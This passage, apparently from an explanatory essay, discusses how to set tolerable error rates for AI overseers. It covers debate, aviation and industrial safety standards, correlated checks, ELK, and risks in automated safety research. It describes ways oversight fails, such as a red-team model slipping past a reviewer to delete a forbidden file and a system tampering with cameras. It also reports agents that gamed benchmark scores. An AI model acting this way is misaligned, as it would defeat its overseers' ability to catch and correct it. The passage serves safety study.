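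The judges also have to be right. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but mistakes in a consistent direction would not, and Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debate would probably mislead people less. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways judges.

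Keeping the error rate low after deployment is conceptually simpler. The company keeps running debates on the agent's work and retraining the agent. The company would need evidence that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to hold a chosen error rate without retraining the model at all. Several overseers score each action the agent proposes, and the system penalises actions whose scores differ greatly from those of a safe default, such as doing nothing. A single number, λ (lambda), sets how heavily the penalty counts. After each action the system updates it:

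new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the tolerable rate of bad outcomes, η sets the size of the steps, and the loss is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. With α at 1% and η at 0.5, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.495 and each good one lowers it by 0.005, so λ takes 99 good outcomes to return to its earlier value. Over time the rate of bad outcomes settles at or below 1%, even if the work changes or an adversary chooses it. In tests on software repairs and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets.

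This is almost exactly what the error-rate view calls for, but it has two limits that matter for the coding example. The system learns only from bad outcomes that somebody notices, so it cannot correct for faults that stay hidden. It also controls a long-run average, which does not help if the first bad outcome is a disaster.

To show that the deployment can tolerate the remaining errors, Buhl and colleagues would estimate how many bad actions it takes to cause unacceptable harm. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them, or two on average, are bad. There is a wide margin if ruining the research takes 20 bad actions, but none if it takes one. They assume that every error does as much harm as it could, as if a hostile agent had chosen it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where several of them worked, explains in its research agenda that a guarantee that leaves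 a small share of failures is weakest when an advanced model can control which failures occur.

A model that does not scheme cannot do this deliberately, so the assumption is stricter than such a model requires. But its errors can still come in groups. An agent that misreads how an experiment stores its data may repeat the mistake in every later step, so that a run has either no bad actions or hundreds.

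Buhl and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch, and they restricted it to low-stakes uses. When a few errors can do great harm, the company cannot wait for retraining to correct the model, and the claim that the deployment tolerates errors is false by definition.

### A threshold for the coding overseer

The threshold is easy to calculate in the coding example. If the overseer misses a share m of the week's 100 seriously faulty changes and each missed fault costs C dollars, the company loses 100 × m × C dollars a week. If it can accept losses of $10,000 a week, m can be at most 100 ÷ C.

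The overseer can miss 10% of faults if each one costs $1,000, but only 0.001%, or one in 100,000, if each one costs $10 million. At 100 faults a week, the lower rate allows about one miss every 19 years. The overseer described earlier, which misses 10%, would be good enough for the first company but would miss 10,000 times too many faults for the second.

False alarms and reviewing time also cost money, and they belong in the same sum:

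weekly cost = 100 × m × C + 9,900 × f × A + 10,000 × R

Here f is the false alarm rate, A is the cost of dealing with one false alarm, and R is the cost of reviewing one change. Suppose a fault costs $1,000 and a false alarm takes an engineer an hour, at $100 an hour. The table compares three ways of handling the week's changes. Both reviewers miss 10% of the faults and reject 1% of the sound changes.

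| Weekly cost | Missed faults | False alarms | Reviewing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Engineers, five minutes per change | $10,000 | $9,900 | $83,300 | $103,200 |
| AI reviewer, 50 cents per change | $10,000 | $9,900 | $5,000 | $24,900 |

The engineers meet the 10% threshold, yet the company would spend slightly less if it reviewed nothing. If each fault cost $10,000 instead, approving everything would cost $1 million a week, and the engineers would be well worth their wages. But they would still let through $100,000 of faults and fail the threshold. An acceptance criterion should therefore check separately whether a method is worth having and whether it makes the work safe enough.

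The company can use the same calculation to choose between strict and lenient overseers. Suppose it could halve the miss rate to 5% by accepting a false alarm rate of 3%. It would catch five more faults a week but handle 198 more false alarms, at a cost of $19,800. The stricter overseer is worth it only if a missed fault costs more than about $4,000.

### How the threshold changes with the use

So far the company has used the overseer as a filter. Other uses lead to different thresholds, even for the same coding model.

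Suppose the overseer only sorts changes for human review. Senior engineers read the changes it flags, and colleagues skim the rest and catch half of the faults there. A fault the overseer misses then costs $500 on average, so the company can accept a miss rate of 20%. The limit on false alarms is tighter. If the senior engineers have time for 200 changes a week and 80 of those are faulty, they can handle 120 false alarms, or about 1.2% of the sound changes. An overseer that flagged 5% of sound changes would send them 495 false alarms a week, and they would start to skim as well.

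When the overseer's verdicts serve as a training reward, a single mistaken approval does almost no damage, because the approved work isn't deployed. The danger is that the overseer will approve a shortcut often enough for the model to learn it. A shortcut earns more reward than honest work if the overseer approves it more often. If honest work succeeds on a share s of the tasks, the overseer approves it with probability s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × m, where f is the share of successful work it rejects and m is the share of failed work it approves. At its usual error rates, the overseer approves honest work 90% of the time on easy tasks, where honest work succeeds nine times in ten. The approval rate falls to 37% on hard tasks, where honest work succeeds three times in ten, and to 14% on very hard ones, where it succeeds once in twenty.

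An overseer used for training therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of shortcut. Even with a low average miss rate, it could be a bad source of reward if it nearly always approved one kind. The thresholds also need to be stricter on harder tasks, which fits Gui's finding that coding models searched for existing fixes mostly on the hardest repairs.

Approving irreversible actions is different because there are few of them and each one matters. Suppose the model requests approval about once a year for a command that would destroy $10 million of data. A budget of $10,000 a week is $520,000 a year, so on average the company could accept a miss rate of about 5%. That seems far too lenient, because a company that loses $10 million in its second year may not survive long enough for years without losses to make up for it. To keep the chance of such a loss below 1% over ten years, the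 company needs a miss rate of about 0.1%.

Even a tolerable error rate of 0.1% is 100 times higher than the 0.001% calculated earlier for $10 million faults, because the overseer now faces one such case a year instead of 100 a week. Removing the model's permission to delete live data may therefore be a cheaper way to meet the standard than building a better overseer.

The error-rate view works least well for research that nobody will recheck, partly because its errors may be connected. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten AI-written papers, each giving evidence that the next model is safe. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is about 10%.

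So the company cannot work out an error rate for the overall conclusion from the error rate per paper unless it knows how the errors are connected. It could set a threshold for the conclusion instead, but it would have few past conclusions to test the overseer on. Some research avoids this problem because other people can measure the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes work of this kind, scored by public benchmarks and automated audits, and warns that its findings may not extend to open-ended research. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate safety case, expects the difficulty to grow. In the podcast episode *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he describes a point beyond which people can no longer usually tell whether a model's work is good, and the models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

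### Numerical standards in aviation and functional safety

Engineers in other industries have set tolerable failure rates for decades. The best-known figure comes from aviation, where the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If a large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could each cause a fatal accident, each kind can happen at most a hundredth as often, or once in a billion hours. The European rules allow less severe failures to happen more often, according to a summary by the aviation training company Sassofia (2024).

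The coding overseer's strictest threshold is lenient by comparison. It allows one missed $10 million fault in 19 years, or about six in a million hours, which is 6,000 times the rate accepted in aviation for a single kind of catastrophic failure.

Factories and chemical plants use the standard IEC 61508 for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as automatic shutdowns. Engineers estimate the danger, work out how much the safety system has to reduce it, and assign the system one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that have to act no more than once a year, each level sets a limit on how often the system may fail when needed. The last column of the table applies these limits, as listed by the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, to the coding example, with 100 faults a week and a budget of $10,000.

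| Level | Failures when needed | Highest cost per fault the company could accept |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | at most 1 in 10 | $1,000 |
| SIL 2 | at most 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| SIL 3 | at most 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 |
| SIL 4 | at most 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |

This comparison uses only the scale, since a coding overseer has to act far more than once a year. On that scale, a fault costing $10 million would require a miss rate at the edge of the strictest level.

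Human reviewers are far less reliable than that. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in its guidance on the standard that designers should typically assume an operator will fail to act correctly one time in ten. Designers may claim one in 100 if they take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regularly check that these are working. Reviewing code is a different job from responding to an alarm, but it is hardly easier. A company that relies on a person to approve a model's changes would need unusual evidence to claim a miss rate below 1%.

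One solution is to combine safeguards. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* includes a chart for choosing the level, and one possible result is that no single electronic system is enough. Two overseers that each miss 1% of faults would together miss 0.01% if their misses were independent. If both overlooked the same faults, the second would add nothing. HSE therefore asks for safeguards that differ in technology, manufacturer or software, and that do not share a power supply or management.

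AI overseers tend to lack this independence. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, and the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. A company that adds a second AI reviewer should measure how many faults both reviewers miss, because multiplying their separate miss rates could make the pair look a hundred times better than it is.

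Deriving the standard from the harm carries over well to AI oversight, and so does limiting how much credit to give a human. The numbers carry over less well. They work best for parts that wear out, such as valves and relays, which fail fairly randomly and which engineers have tested for years. HSE treats design mistakes separately because they are systematic, meaning that the system fails every time the same conditions arise. It asks for careful design, testing and diversity to protect against them. An overseer's mistakes are mostly systematic, and the model it judges may change every few months. It is also very difficult to show by testing alone that an overseer misses fewer than one fault in 10,000.

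Aviation does not rely only on the numbers either. Designers have to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and Sassofia describes the probability ranges as aids to engineering judgement. The equivalent for a coding model would be to keep backups and a quick way to reverse any change, even if the overseer has never missed a serious fault.

### Damage that is hard to price

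Critics of this view can fairly question the $1,000 figure, because faults vary enormously in cost and the rare expensive ones dominate the average. If 99 of the week's 100 faults cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million, the tolerable miss rate is about 0.1%, almost entirely because of that one fault. A company that had never seen such an expensive fault would set its threshold about a hundred times too high.

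A partial answer is to sort faults into classes whose costs differ by a factor of ten or more, as aviation does, and give each class its own threshold. A rough estimate of a fault's cost is often enough for this. The company can also start from the loss it can accept and work out the most a fault can cost. If its overseer misses 10% of faults, or ten a week, and it can accept losses of $10,000 a week, relying on the overseer makes sense only if a fault costs less than $1,000. The engineers then only have to judge whether a typical fault costs more or less than that, and they can probably agree. Any decision to rely on the overseer implies a price for faults, even if the company never names one.

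Judging oversight by the error rate a particular use can tolerate works for software faults, but it works much less well for research on whether the next AI model is safe. Estimates of the harm from a wrong answer in that research differ by many orders of magnitude, so the error rates considered tolerable would too.

### Uses that change

An overseer approved for a harmless use may end up in a dangerous one. For example, a script written for an internal report might become part of the billing system, or the engineers who skimmed the changes the overseer didn't flag might move to other work. The old approval remains in place because nobody made a decision to raise the stakes.

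In principle, tying the standard to the use deals with this, because a new use needs a new approval. Safety engineers already work this way under IEC 61508, which covers later modifications to a system as well as its design. The software company could limit its approval to certain repositories, make it valid only while people skim the unflagged changes, and have the overseer refuse work from other repositories. People are much more likely to still be following a rule after a busy year if a program enforces it than if it is only written in a document.

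A change in the tolerable error rate is harder to notice when the use stays the same and the model changes. Buhl and colleagues recognise in their sketch that continued training may make the agent more capable, and that a more capable agent may be able to do serious harm with fewer bad actions. A deployment that could tolerate 19 bad actions last year might tolerate only three now, so the company would have to repeat the estimate whenever it updates the model.

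They also suggest ways to extend the approach to higher stakes. The agent could propose many actions and have them checked through debate before carrying one out, so that errors occur in proposals instead of real actions. UK AISI mentions averaging over many outputs, so that no decision depends on a single answer. Both ideas would help against occasional errors, but they don't help much if the model makes the same mistake every time.

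### Small errors that accumulate

Christiano himself suggested that even if every decision is low-stakes, the world could still go badly wrong through many small steps, none of which people understand.

Multiplying the number of faults by a fixed cost leaves out the damage faults cause when they interact. At ten missed faults a week, the company's software gains 520 a year, which at $1,000 each comes to the $520,000 the company planned for. But 520 faults form about 135,000 pairs, and if one pair in 100,000 causes a $1 million outage, the company should expect more than one outage from the first year's faults. After two years, twice as many faults form about 540,000 pairs, and the expected damage from interactions quadruples, to more than five outages.

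The undated notes *Low vs high stakes alignment*, by awestover, give a sharper version. Suppose a catastrophe requires 100 conditions, each harmless alone. The first 99 decisions cause no measurable harm, and the hundredth causes the catastrophe. Christiano's definition counts this setting as high-stakes, since the last decision makes an enormous difference. But a company that estimated ρ from past losses before the hundredth decision would have seen none and concluded that the stakes were low.

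The notes suggest treating each condition as a harm in itself. The software company would then estimate the harm of each missed fault from the outages it might later contribute to, and raise that estimate as unrepaired faults build up. It could also pay for a thorough audit every few months to clear out those faults, much as the reset in the safety case stops errors from carrying over between runs. Both remedies depend on finding faults the overseer has already missed, which requires a method that doesn't miss the same kinds of faults.

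## The view that good test results can mislead even without scheming

The software company could work out a tolerable miss rate, find that its overseer meets it on held-out changes, and still be wrong to rely on the overseer, because the test's reference answers may be wrong. If neither the overseer nor the engineers who mark the test can recognise a certain kind of fault, the engineers will mark changes with that fault as sound, and the overseer will be scored as correct for approving them.

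The most pessimistic view of oversight is that good test results often mislead on the tasks that matter most, even when no model is dishonest. Some people who hold this view would reject any method that could plausibly fail badly, whatever its scores. Others accept scores for many tasks but argue that safety research includes tasks for which nobody can produce trustworthy scores.

### Rejecting a method because of one plausible failure

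Paul Christiano described the stricter standard in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted a way of training AI that never leads to what he called egregious misalignment, in which a model strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. One such story is enough for him to reject the method, even if the failure is unlikely and has never appeared in an experiment.

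Christiano sets a low bar for "plausible", saying in the discussion below the essay that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. In one of his stories, a model predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, so its reasoning contains nothing a person would recognise as a diamond or a robber. This story turned out to be inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a milder version, in which the model's concepts are merely unfamiliar, remained plausible, and he went back to improving or replacing the method.

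This standard of avoiding egregious misalignment can matter even for a model that does not scheme, because the central example in this line of work needs no hidden objective. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce video that looks just as good.

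The system has to represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the video correctly. Its developers could therefore add a component called a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on easy cases, in which people know what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when the developers need the reporter. If the people who label the training cases make a few mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

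The coding overseer could have the same defect. Suppose the company trains an AI reviewer on past changes that its engineers understood well, and tests it on 5,000 more of them. It would get every case right whether it had learned to find faults or to predict what the engineers would call a fault. But suppose 30 of the 100 seriously faulty changes each week contain a kind of fault that no engineer at the company would recognise. A reviewer that had learned to find faults would catch these 30, but one that had learned to predict the engineers' judgments would miss them. The company could not find out which reviewer it had by testing on another 50,000 familiar changes.

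Better training data helps only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues considered having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and supply the correct answers. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would then fail. But a reporter could still pass by imitating an observer who thinks of every trick a person could devise, and it would miss tampering that relies on physics no person knows. They found similar gaps when AI assistants helped the operator. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center, the group behind this work, acknowledged that it could describe such a failure for every strategy it had thought of, and that these situations might never arise in practice.

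### Why anyone would prefer this to measured success

The main reason for this view is the worry, raised by Christiano and colleagues, that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. A method that depends on people outwitting the model is an obvious candidate for this kind of failure. Experiments on today's models would not reveal the problem, since people can still catch most of what those models do wrong.

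The standard also has practical advantages for researchers. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and very simple imaginary cases are enough. A method that survived years of attempts to think of such failures would have a good chance of working on AI systems that nobody has designed yet.

The worst-case standard may also be impossible to meet. In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that meets it at 25% to 50%. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight would come and that only experiments would matter. He never proposed doing without experiments, and he expected practical work to dwarf the theory even if the theory succeeded. When readers compared the problem to building bridges, he said he would not expect anyone to be able to design a bridge that stands up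 in the worst case. He thought software was a better comparison, because a careful programmer can hope to guarantee that opening a compressed file will never cause the user's typing to be recorded, whatever the file contains.

The standard is too strict to be useful to a company choosing a code reviewer. Anyone can describe a fault that the reviewer would plausibly miss, and the company's human engineers would fail the standard for the same reason.

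One researcher used to feel some disdain for any technique that could conceivably fail, but he later gave up that attitude. He came to think that a team should write down each technique's limits in detail and use many techniques together, since the combination may be strong even if no single technique would work for every future model. He also expected developers to be able to test their oversight on the models and tasks they care about, so they would have to extrapolate much less.

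The company can then test a failure story with an experiment. It could ask a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the oversight, to train a version of the coding model that writes changes the overseer approves but that delete a particular file on a server the model is not allowed to touch. It is easy to check whether the file is gone. If the team succeeds, the failure is real, and if a capable team tries hard and fails, the story becomes less plausible. Testing failure stories this way seems much better than treating them as an automatic veto. However, the tests cover only the failures that somebody has imagined, and a combination of imperfect techniques is strong only if they do not all fail together.

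### The case against trusting automated safety research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that, even without scheming, serious unnoticed error is likely when AI agents research whether the next model is safe and each new model then helps to assess its successor. They worry about research that fails while everyone believes it has succeeded. They set aside failures that everyone knows about, since the company could then hold back the next model. They do not ask for a method that holds up under every plausible story of how it could fail.

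The argument begins with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Much of science involves such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have confidently given wrong reference answers about the aether, and an overseer that agreed with them would have scored well.

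Physics recovered because people kept testing ideas and discarding the ones that failed. This works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test decisively. It may not work at all for the safety of a powerful model, because releasing a dangerous model may cause harm before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the research agents have to get these judgements right the first time.

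One of the judgements is how to interpret a measurement. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would, so they measure proxies, such as how honestly the model answers test questions or how well a safety technique works on a weaker model. Somebody then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about the property of interest, and a higher score is not enough to tell. The software company also uses a proxy when it counts passed tests, but it soon learns from outages and complaints how well passing tests predicts working software.

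Proxies can omit what later goes wrong. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) identified the model behaviours that led to a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, reproduced them, and found that alignment tests did not screen for most of them. Good results on those tests could therefore have given little reassurance about the incident.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

People also make systematic errors, so all this would apply to human research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect automated research to be worse.

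Optimisation pressure and "alien" mistakes can both make good test results misleading, even without scheming. Optimisation pressure occurs when training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Experiments on training are needed to measure how strong this effect is in practice. Alien mistakes are ones that reviewers do not think to look for, and some may be nearly invisible to them. For example, models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a model might recognise a test written by an AI agent from details no human reviewer would check.

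Errors in AI research are also more correlated than errors in human research. Two rival labs have different staff, training and prejudices, and each has a reason to find the other's mistakes. A thousand copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they may all find the same bad argument convincing.

The volume of work makes each of these problems worse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company's automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People therefore read about one in a million, or fewer, of the records of everything the agents did. The monitors look for harmful behaviour, not bad science, so these figures show how much work there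 is but are little evidence of how well anyone checks the research.

The last reason is that safety arguments for very capable AI may rely on concepts people cannot understand, however long they spend reviewing them. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, whereas the volume and the shared weights already exist.

Automation also makes some errors easier to catch, a point that gets little weight in the argument. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, each agent had to write up its method before seeing any results, and could not change the write-up afterwards. A separate AI monitor compared the write-up with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any way that mattered. It would be hard to get human researchers to work like this on hundreds of experiments. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and might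 miss the same errors they did.

### Combining evidence that shares an assumption

Even if every individual study is sound, people can go wrong in adding them up, as with the ten safety papers that might all depend on one assumption. Suppose the company wants to let its coding model work on live systems for months without supervision. It runs five checks for a serious problem, and each check would miss the problem 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

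0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

But all five checks take place in a sealed test environment, and they all assume that the model behaves there as it would on live systems. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, and that none of the checks would find the problem if it were. The chance that all five miss the problem is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

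This is about 5,000 times higher, and more or better checks of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

| | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Five checks, each missing 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| Ten checks, each missing 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |
| Five checks, each missing 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |
| Five checks, each missing 10%, after cutting the doubt about the assumption to 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

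These figures are the chance of missing a problem that exists. The company also needs to know how likely a problem is after all the checks have come back clean. If it thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a problem, and the checks never raise false alarms, five independent clean results would reduce that chance to about one in 400,000. If the checks all rely on the shared assumption, the chance is still about 1.2%. The company might accept that risk for a coding model with good backups, but not for a model that could do irreversible harm.

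Testing the checks on known problems may or may not expose the weakness. Suppose the company tries them on 1,000 problems found in earlier models. If the assumption fails for about one problem in twenty, about 50 problems will escape all five checks, and the company will see that the checks' failures are linked. But if the assumption held for every earlier model and is false for the new one, the checks will look independent on all 1,000 problems, however carefully the company held out its data.

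One reader of a summary of Bowkis and colleagues' paper pointed to a similar failure in finance. Before the 2008 crash, analysts priced investments built from bundled loans using estimates of how likely the loans were to fail together. Those estimates came from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable for the conditions its data described, but the combined position was disastrous when prices fell.

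Comparing the checks in pairs is not enough either, because several checks can be linked even when no two of them are. Suppose three reviewers look for 100 faults, which fall into four groups of 25. All three miss group A, and each also misses a different one of the other three groups. Each reviewer then misses 50 faults, and any two of them both miss 25, as we would expect if their misses were independent. But if their misses were independent, all three would miss about 12 or 13 of the same faults, and they actually miss 25.

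Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods do not handle this step. In debate, for example, a claim usually follows from its parts by deduction, whereas a safety assessment has to weigh many uncertain and connected results. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network showing which evidence depends on which assumptions, and this would help with the links somebody has noticed. The company could also ask an agent to pick the few studies that matter most, but it would then be relying on the agent's judgement of which those are.

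### Replies to the argument

Another reader thought the paper gives too much weight to false confidence and too little to bad evidence. People who delegate work to someone they trust less usually discount the results. If they know that AI research contains errors but not where, they may treat millions of AI-written papers as worth only thousands of human ones and stay close to what they believed before, in which case the main harm would be wasted effort.

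This is probably right about careful readers, but an ordinary discount is too small when the checks share a flaw. Suppose the company's managers distrust the five checks and assume that each misses 20% of problems, twice the measured rate. They would still put the chance that all five miss a problem at about one in 3,000, when it is really one in 20. To reach one in 20 by discounting each check separately, they would have to assume that each misses 55% of problems, and nothing in the test results would support that assumption.

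A specialist in testing physical AI systems replied that a good part of the fuzzy work can become measurable. Testers can list the situations that matter, measure how many the tests have covered, and check whether the system behaved acceptably in each. When they discover a new kind of failure, they can add it to the list and check for it from then on. The specialist conceded that the method does not help to combine correlated evidence or show that a proxy is relevant, and that the list is never complete. The method still narrows the problem, and it suits a model that is not scheming because such a model does not look for situations the testers left out.

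People more optimistic about automation add that humans will keep reviewing the important results for some time, and can change the agents' instructions when they see an error repeated. They also think that most of the small judgements in a research project matter little, but it is hard to know which ones matter. An agent decides how to organise its code, which results to plot and which odd results to mention, and a reviewer who sees only the finished paper may never learn that it made these choices.

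Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test such judgement on questions that are already settled. Testers could take a research project that finished after the model's training cutoff, give the model the team's notes, code and meeting records up to some point, and ask it to continue. They could compare its conclusions with what the team found. They could also ask it to forecast sets of connected events, which would directly test whether it can combine correlated evidence.

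These tests would make part of the dispute empirical, and a pessimist seems to have little reason to object to running them. But the questions researchers have settled are probably easier than the ones they haven't. The test set also needs to include both good and bad work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewing tools rejected both of the papers that agents had written. Since neither paper deserved acceptance, we can't tell from this result whether the tools recognise quality or reject everything. Similarly, if a history test contained only bold ideas that turned out to be right, an overseer could score well just by liking bold ideas.

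Their proposals for training agents run into the original difficulty. An agent could practise on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope of getting better at designing new tests. But somebody still has to judge the new designs to find out whether the practice worked, unless researchers come to understand generalisation well enough to predict the result.

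Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which an agent replaces a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A separate agent tries to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions is the compactification's score. People would have far less to read and fewer hidden connections to trace, but if the original papers all share a false assumption, a good compactification would reproduce their false conclusion. Another of their proposals, a test of how well people find errors, seems more useful for setting a criterion. A red team plants errors in a collection of papers, other people look for them with AI help, and the researchers record which kinds of error they miss.

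### Which tasks test scores can settle

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* responds to the argument by choosing tasks to which it does not apply. The agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including agreeing with users' false beliefs and making claims that a source does not support. For each failure, they could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better than the original model on the hidden benchmark. Methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise this way, which supports the worry about proxies but suggests that using several benchmarks is a partial remedy. Monitoring found cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, in 2.4%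 of 1,601 runs, which the researchers excluded.

People had already chosen the benchmarks and checked them at length, and the agents' success does not show that the benchmarks measure what matters. But once people accept the benchmarks, they can use the scores to settle which method does better on them. On this view, whether a task is open to an empirical criterion depends on whether people can learn the right answer without relying on the judgement they are testing, and before a mistake does serious harm.

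| Task | How people learn the right answer | Can test scores settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a known bug | The software works or it fails | Mostly |
| Reducing a failure that has agreed benchmarks | New benchmarks and audits | Yes, for what the benchmarks measure |
| Choosing a research direction | Results, often years later | Partly, using completed projects |
| Judging whether honesty tests predict honesty in use | The model's behaviour after release | Not in advance, for a dangerous model |
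| Combining all the evidence that the next model is safe | Events after release | Not in advance, though connected forecasts give some practice |

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes much the same distinction but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It expresses the most optimism about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and suggests doing a lot of this research first to help with the conceptual work that is harder to evaluate.

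Fabien Roger, who works on empirical AI safety, drew a related lesson from reading about decisions in the Second World War. Planners on all sides were often badly wrong, for example about how much damage a small amount of targeted bombing would do, and had to change strategy during the war. He suggested that AI companies' risk reports should perhaps focus less on detailed estimates of how well each safeguard works, like those made for nuclear power plants, and more on how much feedback from reality the company will get before it is too late. The software company could rely on such feedback for its coding overseer, since many missed faults cause trouble within days and engineers can usually reverse the change. It could rely on feedback much less for a fault that lies dormant for years, or for a model whose first serious failure cannot be undone.

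## Average accuracy and the rate of rare, serious errors

Feedback from real use is a good way to correct frequent, minor mistakes, but a company cannot wait to learn from a mistake that happens once a year and ruins the company. It needs to know beforehand how often its overseer makes such mistakes, and average accuracy may not show this.

Suppose the software company is choosing between two overseers. Overseer A misjudges 2% of changes, with the same error rate for faulty and sound ones, so it misses 2 of the week's 100 faulty changes. Overseer B misjudges only 1% of changes, but half of its errors are on faulty ones, so it misses 50. In the table, a missed fault costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $100, as before.

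| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% |
| Faulty changes missed | 2 | 50 |
| Sound changes rejected | 198 | 50 |
| Weekly cost of errors | $21,800 | $55,000 |

Overseer B is more accurate, but its errors cost more than twice as much. As with the overseer that approved everything, missed faults barely lower its accuracy because so few changes are faulty.

The average is the right measure if all errors do about the same amount of harm. Overseer B misses 48 more faults than A but raises 148 fewer false alarms, so B is better if a missed fault does less than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true of an overseer that checks the wording of internal messages. The average also suits the low-stakes settings described earlier, where harm comes from many small mistakes, as long as the test has the same mix of cases as the real work. It also takes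 fewer test cases to measure, because errors of any kind are more common than serious ones.

Counting an overseer's known weaknesses can make a reliable overseer look bad. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Likewise, if a red team finds 100 changes that fool the overseer, the company still has to ask how often such changes occur.

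Zhao therefore distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to decide whether to accept a system. A driving instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, whereas an examiner tries to see how the learner will drive on ordinary roads. Both kinds of test are useful, but the failure rate in fault-finding tests is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

### What a clean test shows

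Suppose the company gives its overseer n changes with known serious faults, and the overseer catches them all. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, we would see no misses less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three.

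To show that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, the overseer therefore has to catch about 30,000 faults in a row. Changes without faults do not count, because they contain nothing to miss. At 100 serious faults a week, the company would need almost six years to collect enough. It could plant faults instead, and an AI reviewer that costs 50 cents per change would review all 30,000 for $15,000. But someone would have to check that the planted faults were serious and resembled real ones.

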